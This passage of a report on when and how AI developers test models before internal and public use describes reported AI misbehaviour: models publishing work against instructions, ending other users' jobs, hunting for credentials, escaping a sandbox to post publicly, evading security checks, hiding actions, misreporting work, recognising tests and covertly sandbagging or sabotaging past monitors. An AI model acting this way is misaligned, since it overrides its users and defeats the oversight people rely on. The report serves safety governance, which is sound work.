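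| Scope | Lists the permitted systems and actions, states what any internet access is for, and checks that fictional names do not match real ones | Two team members disagree about whether an action is allowed |
| Live logs | Performs a harmless forbidden action, such as contacting an outside server that the team owns | The monitor misses the action, or nobody receives the alert |
| Stop conditions | Writes down which events end a run automatically and which need a human decision, then rehearses a shutdown | The shutdown fails, or nobody is on call |
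| Authority to start | Names one person who reviews the results of the other checks and approves the run | Any check is unfinished |

The person who approves the run should look at the test results directly, especially when another company has built the environment. Anthropic and Irregular each misunderstood the set-up, so a verbal assurance from either would have passed the mistake on. Everyone on the team should be able to stop a run, even though only one person can start it.

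If a monitor ends a run, the testers should record it as stopped, not failed. Otherwise, a model that often breaks the rules would appear less capable than it is. Live monitoring can miss outside access or cheating, so the testers should search the finished transcripts for signs of either before calculating a score. If they find a fault in the environment, they should set aside every run it could have affected, including those in which the model attacked nobody.

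## Testing before staff begin to use a model

An isolated test environment no longer protects a company's systems once its staff begin using the model for their own work. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, the company gave its staff access to an early version on 24 February 2026. It announced the model six weeks later and offered it only to selected partners. If Anthropic had run its safety tests only in the last two weeks before the announcement, staff would have been using the model for a month before testing began.

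According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), staff used the model for important work, including research, model training, security and safeguards. The model did some of this work without frequent human involvement.

### Why a test before release can come too late

METR compared pre-release testing of AI with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which come before sale because the main danger is to the customer. An AI model can endanger the public before it has any customers if someone steals its weights, an employee misuses it or the model sabotages research. METR therefore asked developers to at least test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

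Testing a model before staff use it does not prevent theft. A company that finds a danger can stop its staff from using the model, but someone could still steal the weights. Strong security therefore has to be in place before training produces a model worth stealing.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks the danger begins even earlier. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes him as saying that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable misaligned model would already cause harm during training or internal tests. The break-in at Hugging Face supports his view. It happened during an evaluation, so requiring tests before staff use would not have prevented it. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It acknowledged in August that this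 monitoring had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

METR has also studied how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta use unreleased models internally. In May 2026, the podcast host Wiblin reported METR's conclusion that models now had the means, motive and opportunity to run small "rogue deployments", in which they would pursue their own goals within a company without its permission.

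Some models may never reach a pre-release test. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expected companies to deploy their most advanced systems internally first. Apollo Research, which published the paper, adds that some systems may only ever be used internally. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, describes a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that Anthropic intends only for internal use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found that American and European rules may also miss such models.

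A stricter test before public release could delay that release, and *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that such delays widen the gap between the models that companies use themselves and those available to everyone else. Requiring the test before staff use avoids this problem because it delays internal use as well.

### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used to let staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready. Mythos Preview improved so much during training that, for 24 hours, Anthropic kept the first usable version out of its coding agent, Claude Code, and out of other internal tools in which the model could act by itself. Only a small testing group had access during that time. Anthropic wanted to reduce the risk that a misaligned model would act against the company from inside its systems.

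During that day, specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen light assessments in parallel. They included:

- an automated audit, in which another AI model created situations that might lead Mythos Preview to misbehave
- a version of that audit in which researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test
- tests of whether the model could evade safeguards, and whether it deliberately underperformed on dangerous-capability tests
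- measurements of how much it could work out without writing down its reasoning
- a replay of a week of real prompts that staff had given to coding agents, with a monitor reviewing the results afterwards
- a review of the model's recent behaviour in training
- attempts by security specialists to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most sensitive cryptographic keys

The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Even under pressure, the model refused to help steal weights or keys. In one test it told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it.

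The team also found reasons for caution. Mythos Preview was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. It could do more reasoning without writing it down, which would make a harmful plan harder to detect. It also sometimes misrepresented its work, for example by reporting steps it had not carried out or submitting proofs it had identified as wrong.

Anthropic's research leaders reviewed the team's combined recommendation and then lifted the block. Anthropic describes the review as a coarse check for the most acute risks of internal use. A pass could support a decision to begin internal use, but it was weak evidence that the model would behave well in every job staff might give it.

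### What the review missed

The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions of the model. One version published a piece of internal work on a public website against the user's wishes. When a researcher asked another version to end one evaluation job, it shut down similar jobs belonging to every user, despite warnings to be careful. Early versions also looked for login details that staff had not given them and got round limits on their permissions. In rare cases they tried to hide what they had done.

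Anthropic attributed these actions to reckless attempts to finish the assigned task, not to a hidden aim. It changed the training several times in response. The final version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake, but Anthropic did not see it misbehave as severely as in the early incidents.

Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky the early versions were when it gave them to staff. On tests of the model's inclinations alone, every version seemed safer than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. The added risk came from the model's greater ability, and from staff trusting it with harder work and supervising it less. Anthropic compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. A behaviour test that gives both models the same tasks cannot measure this added risk, so testers also need to try the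 harder jobs that staff will give the new model.

In a retrospective, Anthropic concluded that the review had not tested the model enough on long tasks, which were the review's main concern. The automated auditor could not easily simulate very long sessions convincingly. Restricting access to a small group protected the company, but that group could not try the variety of work the rest of the staff would later bring. The 24-hour limit led testers to focus on the most blatant failures. They had also not rehearsed the tests on an earlier checkpoint, which would have let them fix technical problems beforehand.

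The rarity of the behaviour made it even harder to find. During internal use, Anthropic's monitoring detected attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. By the rule of three, testers would need at least 30,000 responses from similar work for a 95% chance of seeing one attempt:

3 ÷ 0.0001 = 30,000

Anthropic found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002% of responses, so testers would need to check at least 1.5 million responses to be fairly sure of seeing it. They need fewer if they choose situations that provoke the behaviour they are testing for. Mythos Preview, for example, most often tried to get round a restriction when it lacked the access it needed or when a fault stopped it from finishing a task.

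Anthropic also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing the model. It did not think these errors posed a significant risk at the model's level of ability, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. It plans to repeat the review for future models, with rehearsals and more tests inside the software that staff use.

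### Whether the model recognised a test

Anthropic estimates that in about 29% of transcripts from its main behaviour suite, Mythos Preview considered the possibility that it was being tested but did not mention this in its written output. Researchers first removed scenarios that openly mentioned testing or monitoring. They then used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short descriptions in ordinary language, and looked for descriptions of an evaluation at the point where the model was about to respond.

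The estimate comes from Anthropic's fuller assessment of the model, but the 24-hour review used the same kind of automated audit. If a model detects a test, it may behave better than in ordinary work, and a good result would then be weaker evidence of how it behaves towards staff and their systems.

The researchers examined 465 transcripts from internal coding to see how often the model had the same suspicion in real work. They found signs of it in seven of about 2,700 responses, or roughly 0.3%. This is not directly comparable with the 29% figure, which counts conversations. Among responses in the test suite, 7.6% showed signs that the model recognised a test and another 9.4% were unclear. Signs of suspicion were therefore more than 20 times as common in the suite as in ordinary coding. Some of this difference may come from the subject matter, because real work with high stakes could also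 make a model suspicious.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. When researchers suppressed the internal signs that an early version of Mythos Preview recognised a test, its misaligned behaviour increased moderately. It became more willing to cooperate with misuse, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The audit therefore probably made Mythos Preview look somewhat safer than it was, but the early version still behaved better with this intervention than Opus 4.6 did without it.

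The measurement is uncertain. A second method of detecting suspicion agreed only weakly with the first, and Anthropic had not applied the new measurement to earlier models. Testers can still use the measurement to find unconvincing scenarios. Mythos Preview was especially likely to suspect a test when a scenario threatened it with shutdown or gave it great freedom in a high-stakes setting.

### OpenAI's long-running model

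OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar experience with an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a conjecture in geometry, but its persistence also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

In one case, staff told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but it followed the benchmark's instructions to post them publicly. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted its results on a public website. In another case, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem and deliberately evaded a security check that had stopped it. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured failures of this kind.

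OpenAI paused internal use and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions. Because a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result, it added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause the work and prompt the user to examine it. OpenAI says improvement on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use, but gives no figures.

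OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. One missed command would have ended every process the model was allowed to end on one machine, but the command timed out. Testers should rate such an action by what it would have done, since a similar command might succeed.

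OpenAI acknowledges that the replays did not always reproduce the original misbehaviour. A model's actions are partly random, and OpenAI could not reconstruct every environment exactly. If the model behaved well in one replay, it might simply have taken a different path that time. The replays also covered only failures that OpenAI had already noticed, so they were weak evidence about new ones.

OpenAI then restored limited internal access under continued monitoring. Several weeks later, on 20 July, it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since.

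### OpenAI's gate for Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "blocking" alignment evaluations that developers had to complete before staff could use Astra models widely. After the evaluations, OpenAI restricted use for an initial period before letting more staff use the models as coding agents. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls the evaluations a mandatory gate. The restricted period addresses a weakness in Anthropic's earlier procedure, which released an early version of Mythos Preview for widespread staff use after one day of review. But the card's section on internal deployment does not give the pass mark, the length of the restricted period or who made the decision.

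OpenAI has published alignment results for Astra but does not say which of them it used to decide whether staff could begin using the model. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test used hard tasks from the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and gave the model a chance to attack the surrounding system instead of solving the task. OpenAI reports that Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests without production safeguards, while Astra never did.

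*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that a model could pass many of the published tests while only pretending to be aligned. OpenAI warned in the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Its *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra could underperform undetected when researchers tried to make it evade monitoring, and that it sometimes completed sabotage tasks without the monitors noticing. Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that it would probably be unable to catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

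Most of this evidence comes from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, so it does not show that the model does so without being told to. But the gate and the later monitoring share a weakness, because both rely on someone detecting misbehaviour. Restricting what the model can access still gives some protection when detection fails.

### Whether limited use is part of testing

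OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. On this view, a company should begin with limited use, watch it closely, and turn each failure into a new test before giving more people access. Anthropic's experience supports this argument, since internal use revealed serious problems that the 24-hour review had missed.

The opposing view is that limited use of an insufficiently tested model is itself dangerous. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* points out that companies use powerful unreleased models to write security-critical code, including code that protects the systems the models run on. The post calls for companies to monitor this work. In a comment, its author adds that a breach of containment during internal testing might be irreparable. A model that weakened the monitoring system could also keep the company from learning of the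 failure.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the company can undo the harm. OpenAI quickly closed its long-running model's public post, but other people had already seen it, and six later record entries on the benchmark cited it. The leak concerned a method for training a small language model faster, but if the model had published login details or its own weights, closing the post would not have undone the harm.

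Limited use can count as part of testing if the model can access only systems that the company could repair if the model damaged them. Staff can give the model copies of code and data, and temporary logins that work only for the task. The model should have no access to its own weights or the monitoring system, and a person should approve anything before it leaves the company.

It is usually more important to limit what the model can reach than how many people use it. Suppose, for illustration, that a model seriously misbehaves in one of every 10,000 sessions. A group of 20 people who each run 50 sessions a day would produce 1,000 sessions daily:

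chance of at least one incident in a day = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 10%

chance of at least one in 30 days = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^30,000 ≈ 95%

If 1,000 people used the model at the same rate, there would be about five incidents a day on average, and almost certainly at least one on the first day. The company would learn much faster, but it could accept those incidents only if narrow permissions kept each one small. Letting many people use the model with narrow permissions is one way to ease the conflict Anthropic described between a small testing group and varied work.

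The company also needs monitoring that can stop an action before it does damage. OpenAI's session monitor lets the user decide whether to continue after a pause, which is a practical way to handle false alarms. For a serious alert, someone else should decide, because the user may be too eager to finish the task.

To roll back a failure, the company must be able to withdraw the model, revoke its login credentials and restore whatever it changed. This requires a complete record of the model's actions, stored where the model cannot alter it. Rolling back cannot undo a leak or a theft of weights, so technical limits have to prevent them.

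Replaying recorded work can reduce the need for early access. Anthropic's week of prompts and OpenAI's 54,000 coding tasks gave testers some of the variety of real use without letting the model act on live systems. But during a long task, a new model may soon take steps that the original session did not contain, and the simulation then has to generate results that were never recorded. Limited use after the gate is therefore still useful, but it should not replace the tests that a company can run safely beforehand.

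### Designing the gate

1. List everything the gate blocks. This should include coding agents, automated research, data generation, and any use of the model to check other models. Specialised internal versions need their own entries.

2. Choose the decision-maker and the stopping rules before testing begins. One rule might be that any attempt to disable monitoring blocks internal use until the team has found and fixed the cause. The decision-maker should not be responsible for meeting the launch date.

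3. Rehearse on an earlier checkpoint. The team should run every test in full, repair the ones that fail for technical reasons and record how long each takes.

4. Base the tests on the work that staff plan to give the model. Testers should use the same software, with copies of the internal systems, and include sessions as long as the longest planned task. They should also add the obstacles that provoked trouble elsewhere, such as missing permissions, outages and conflicting instructions. Where possible, researchers should compare how often the model suspects a test with how often it does so in real work.

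5. Let the tests determine the length of the gate. A task that runs for three days will not fit into a 24-hour review. If the company cannot wait, it should grant less access after the short review and keep the remaining restrictions until the long tests are complete.

6. Open access in stages. The table gives a starting point.

| Stage | Users | Access | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
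| Gate | A small testing group | Copies of internal systems, with no internet | The tests are complete and the decision-maker approves |
| Limited use | Staff from many teams | Only systems that the company can restore; a person approves any outside action | Enough long sessions without a serious incident, and a successful shutdown rehearsal |
| Wider use | Most staff | Live systems needed for each task | Monitoring continues, and a major new version returns to the gate |

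The planner should use the rule of three to decide in advance how many independent sessions are enough. The result applies only to similar work with similar permissions, so the team needs new evidence before it gives the model harder tasks or more access.

7. After a serious failure, stop the affected use and restore the systems. The team should then turn the incident into several tests and keep some of them out of training, so that they can show whether the correction works in unfamiliar situations. It should replay each one many times. The corrected model then returns to the gate.

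## Rules on when to test and when to test again

The companies that build frontier models write most of the rules on when to test them, and can change those rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that early company policies typically called for tests before deployment, during training and after deployment. The current policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ in what triggers a test, whether internal use counts, what staff must finish before the next step, and who can decide to go ahead.

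### Anthropic's schedule of reports

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets deadlines for reports instead of tests. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report with its evaluation results and its reasons for continuing to develop and release its models. From October 2024, the policy required a comprehensive assessment whenever effective compute grew fourfold or six months of post-training improvements had accumulated, but the current version has no such trigger.

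When Anthropic releases a model it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has analysed, it publishes a separate risk analysis at the same time instead of waiting for the next Risk Report. A smaller upgrade gets a system card, but its risk analysis can wait for that report. Each report covers the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model released the day after that date might not appear in a Risk Report for about seven months.

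The policy covers only some internal use. An unreleased model is covered if Anthropic judges that its risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. Any model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research is covered automatically. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of making this judgment, but staff may have been using the model for weeks before it makes the judgment.

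Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether an assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If the decision depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risks other AI systems already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve it. Otherwise, the two executives inform the board and the Trust afterwards. When the policy calls for an outside review, the reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism can arrive after the decision.

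### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's rules

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains the rule against releasing a High capability model before the safeguards are sufficient. According to Lehane, it also requires OpenAI to slow or stop work on a system it cannot adequately safeguard. A separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties. When OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May, the company described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, with some practices that go beyond the law.

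Under the Governance Framework, a covered model goes through evaluations before deployment. OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model has reached a new risk tier. It weighs the scores alongside other evidence, such as expert red-teaming, and does not deploy the model while the remaining risk is unacceptable. It also records which foreseeable changes would undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. This record is similar to the expiry entry in the template for recording conditions.

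The Governance Framework covers internal use only where a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI's newer practice is stricter, because it requires a safety review before any model moves from research to internal deployment. But OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and that a board committee may oversee them, so deployment could go ahead without either.

Google DeepMind runs its full assessment before a model's first external release, so staff may already be using the model by then. Under an earlier version of the company's framework, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council approve the response plan for a model that reaches an alert threshold.

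A company that finds a rule inconvenient can also change it. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026, although it described several of the changes as minor. Its board must approve each revision, and the company publishes the new version no later than the day it takes effect. OpenAI allows itself 30 days to publish a material update, so outsiders could be judging the company by rules it has already replaced.

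### Duties to publish and duties to test

A duty to publish makes a company disclose what it did, so a company that ran few tests can comply by describing those few. A duty to test keeps the model off the market until the company has finished testing, whether or not outsiders see the results.

California's SB 53 mainly requires major developers to publish information. They have to publish and follow a safety framework, and they have to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model. The law leaves the choice of tests to the company. But if a company promises in its framework to run certain tests before deployment, skipping them could break the law.

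OpenAI uses its Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, so its promise to evaluate models before deployment has legal weight. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed that a vague promise has less weight. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's separate compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal use. If Calvin is right, the duty to follow that framework does not protect the public from a model that only staff use.

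The EU's code of practice requires both initial and repeat assessments. A company that signs it has to assess a model's risks before putting it on the European market and document the result in a Model Report. OpenAI says it will repeat the assessment and update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. It also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

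A rule that requires testing before release can still allow a premature evaluation if it does not specify which version to test. A careful rule would require either a test of the release version or a written argument that the results from an earlier version still apply.

| Rule | What starts a test or report | Internal use | What must be finished first | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Every three to six months; release of a significantly more capable model | Only models with significantly greater risks | A published analysis, if the new model is significantly more capable | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and trust |
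| OpenAI's Governance Framework | Deployment; a material change; a six-month check | In some cases | Evaluations, and a finding that the remaining risk is acceptable | OpenAI, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind's framework | First external release; a materially better later version | May begin before the full assessment | The full assessment | Internal governance bodies |
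| EU code of practice | Release in the EU; a material change; a six-month check | Not the usual trigger | A risk assessment and a Model Report | The company, under EU supervision |
| SB 53 | Release of a new frontier model | Depends largely on the company's framework | A transparency report, and any test the framework promises | The company, which must follow its framework |

### Evidence before training continues

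Most of these rules apply near the end of development, but a model can become dangerous during training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

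The proposal covers technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main recommendations:

- Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, and penalise attempts to exploit the test environment.
- They should track how often the model recognises a test, and set a level at which this blocks further progress.
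- Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide its intentions there.
- Checkpoints from the training run should try to break out of the sandbox, after a safety analysis, so that engineers can find and close gaps.
- A live monitor should alert someone on call and automatically pause the run before the model causes harm.
- Developers should store records of the model's actions where nobody can alter them.

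Suppose a developer has trained a model for three weeks and wants to train it for three more. Under this approach, it would first have to show that the sandbox holds against the current checkpoint, that the monitor catches misbehaviour, and that staff have investigated any incidents so far. Because this evidence comes from the model at week three but has to support a claim about the model up to week six, the developer needs a safety buffer for any ability the model might gain in between. It also has to gather new evidence before continuing past week six.

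Deciding whether to continue training requires different evidence from deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI says it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls as the model gains access to the outside world. Strong evidence that a sandbox works may justify further training, but it cannot show that the model will behave well outside the sandbox.

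OpenAI called these guidelines initial and said it was still working on a framework to codify them. They apply to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment, so they would not replace the later gates. By November, the company said it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. thezvi thought the full proposal would be a large improvement on current practice but was unsure whether it would be enough.

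### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, less than a month after it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cancelled the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that OpenAI did so because the new model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

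OpenAI decided not to release that version but hoped to use the same base model for further training. It said GPT-6.1 Astra was not among the models whose training it had paused that month after an agent got around its internet restrictions.

The case shows that test results can stop a launch even when a company has strong commercial reasons to proceed. It also shows why behaviour tests need repeating for each new version. OpenAI would have missed both problems if it had assumed that GPT-6 Astra's results applied to a successor from the same family.

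The case is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a model that was dangerous but useful. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the decision as normal business, because the model would not have been good for users. A company might withhold such a model for commercial reasons alone. OpenAI also gave up relatively little by waiting, since GPT-6 Astra was so new.

It is also unclear which published rule, if any, required OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. The risk tiers in the Governance Framework mostly describe what a model can do, but OpenAI withheld this model because of what it tended to do. Outsiders could learn more from the next case if OpenAI published in advance how much worse than its predecessor a model may score on each behaviour before the company stops its release. They would also need to know about any models that scored badly and were released anyway, because one cancelled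 release doesn't show how often bad scores lead to cancellation.

### What should trigger another test

A released model may need new tests because the developer has changed it or because the world around it has changed. The rules cover most such changes, but each trigger for retesting has a weakness.

| Trigger | What the rules require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More training | OpenAI reassesses the risk if a material change in capabilities undermines its earlier case | It may need a test to find out whether capabilities have changed |
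| New tools | OpenAI reassesses if new uses or integrations undermine its case by materially raising the risk | Customers can add tools that OpenAI does not know about |
| Changed safeguards | Anthropic reports noteworthy changes, usually in its next Risk Report | The report may come months after the change |
| An incident | OpenAI reassesses if a serious incident undermines its case | Someone has to notice the incident |
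| Elapsed time | OpenAI considers an update every six months; Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six | A great deal can change between the dates |

Repeating the full test only if a model has changed "materially" is circular, because the company may need a test to find out whether it has. OpenAI partly addresses this with lighter evaluations, which it may run when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risk has changed. This would be more reliable if every update automatically triggered a lighter evaluation, because the people who made the update would not have to decide whether it was important enough to test.

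OpenAI's examples of events that call for a reassessment do not include a change to the safeguards. The general rule would still cover a change that weakened them, but only if someone noticed the weakening. A separate rule that called for reassessment after any change to a classifier, its threshold or its policy would be easier to follow, because engineers can see such changes in the configuration record.

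A rule that requires retesting after an incident works only as well as the company's monitoring. Anthropic's earliest break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, so it could not have triggered a retest during that time. A company should therefore also count incidents at other companies as triggers, as Anthropic did when it searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure.

Test results can go out of date even if the model doesn't change, because attackers find new jailbreaks and build better scaffolds. OpenAI makes three exceptions to its six-month check. It does not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code. The one-month exception is reasonable as long as the new model launches on schedule. If the launch is delayed,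 OpenAI should carry out the check immediately, because a series of short delays could otherwise postpone it indefinitely.

### Models that learn during use

These triggers assume that a model stays the same between updates. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains what happens when this assumption fails. The argument has four steps:

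1. A developer normally trains a model, freezes its weights, tests it and then deploys it.
2. The test result applies to the deployed model because the weights have not changed.
3. A model that learns during use changes its weights as it responds to people.
4. After enough learning, users have a model that nobody has tested, although the developer has not released a new version.

When a chatbot remembers a user's name or looks up a document, it adds information to what the model reads, and someone can delete that information if it causes harm. But researchers do not yet know how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights once the model has learned it.

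The article describes an imaginary coding assistant that passes its tests and then learns from users for six months. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting such flaws. Other users, many with good reasons, object when it refuses a request, so it learns that giving way usually satisfies people and gradually refuses less often. It may also learn to recognise the formal style of a safety test and behave more cautiously during one. Nobody attacks the model or intends these changes.

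Safety training may not last, because it is stored in the same weights as the model's other knowledge. Neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge as they learn, so a model could forget how to refuse dangerous requests just as it could forget a programming language.

If a model is tested continuously and also learns from the tests, it may learn to pass them without becoming safer. Testers could avoid this by running each test on a copy of the current model with learning switched off, then deleting the copy.

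Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also suggests "drift bounds", which would limit how far a model may move from its tested state and require a new evaluation if it moves further. The comparison has to be with the tested version and not with last week's. Suppose a model refuses 98% of a fixed set of harmful requests when the developer tests it, and this rate falls by a quarter of a percentage point each week. A developer who compares each week with the one before, and acts on a drop of two points, will never act:

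refusal rate after 26 weeks = 98% − (26 × 0.25) = 91.5%

Comparing each week's result with the original would trigger a new evaluation after eight weeks, if the measurements were precise enough. Testers would need about 1,100 independent requests for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 98% to 96%. They should also change some of the requests, because a model could keep refusing familiar ones while becoming more willing to answer others.

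Other proposals include keeping a log of what the model has learned, separating the parts that store safety behaviour from the parts that learn, and using interpretability to check whether the mechanisms behind refusals still work. None of these methods is mature. In January 2026, the article described continual learning at scale as some way off for frontier models. A developer who wants to introduce it sooner could let a separate copy of the model learn in batches, then freeze and test that copy after each batch before releasing it to users. The model would adapt more slowly, but testers would again have a fixed version to test.

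### Fixed intervals and event triggers

Outsiders can easily check whether a company has kept to a fixed interval, because they need only the dates. But a fixed interval can also encourage rushed work. Anthropic (2026) reports that an early round of evaluations finished three days after its three-month deadline. The company said the extra days improved the elicitation, but some of its evaluations still lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic extended the interval to six months so that its teams could do more thorough work.

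A longer interval allows better tests but leaves more time for a dangerous ability to appear between them. Measuring the interval in compute helps with models that improve quickly but does not remove the problem. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* points out that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. In-context learning is not itself dangerous, but the paper argues that another ability could change the risk over a threefold increase or less. A company that tested only after every fourfold increase could miss such a change.

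Event triggers require a test only when something has changed, which avoids repeating an expensive test on an unchanged model. Their main weakness is that the company decides whether an event counts. Staff under commercial pressure may be reluctant to call an improvement "significant" if that would delay a launch.

Using both event triggers and a maximum interval between tests is safer than relying on either alone. Every defined event should start a short test, and any worrying result should start a full one. The maximum interval should apply even if nobody has reported an event, because the company may have failed to notice a change. The full test should have its own time allowance, and a team that needs three more days should be able to take them, provided the model gains no new users or permissions in the meantime.

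### The cost of waiting

A strict gate is useful only if the company is prepared to stop at it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. The 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

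Anthropic argues that a careful company's pause could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The policy now requires delay in two situations, both involving models capable of automating AI research. Anthropic must delay as needed if it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's own are weaker. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases.

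Critics such as Calvin object that this abandons the commitment to stop even if rivals continue. A company in a close race can almost always argue that a rival will go ahead, so the conditions for a compulsory delay may rarely hold. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which a responsible company pauses while careless ones continue, has not yet arisen. Competition is an argument against stopping, but it gives little reason to skip a test. A company that continues despite a bad result at least knows the risk it is accepting and can strengthen its monitoring.

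Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to meet a higher safety standard, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, considered the delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He put the usual gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, so six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that gap.

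Shared rules would reduce the competitive disadvantage of waiting because competitors would have to follow them too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing. As Mathur describes the proposal, companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Regulators could block training, internal use or commercial release if they judged the risk unacceptable.

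OpenAI has also proposed common standards, under which a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass an agreed capability threshold. According to InfoCom, a Greek news site, the thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without crossing a threshold defined by perplexity alone, so the other evaluations OpenAI suggests would have to cover those gains. The proposal does not specify how the thresholds would be enforced.

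Until shared rules exist, a company can make its own gates less disruptive by planning for them. It should rehearse the tests and leave time in the launch schedule for at least one failed test, a correction and a full repeat, because a schedule that works only if the model passes the first time pressures everyone to conclude that it passed.

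## Finding missing conditions in a published evaluation

Customers, journalists and regulators rarely see a company's gates or launch schedule, so they usually have to judge a safety evaluation from the system card, the launch announcement and whatever the outside testers publish. These documents often contain enough to show that a condition was missing, although the relevant sentence may be in a footnote many pages from the claim it affects.

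### A procedure for the reader

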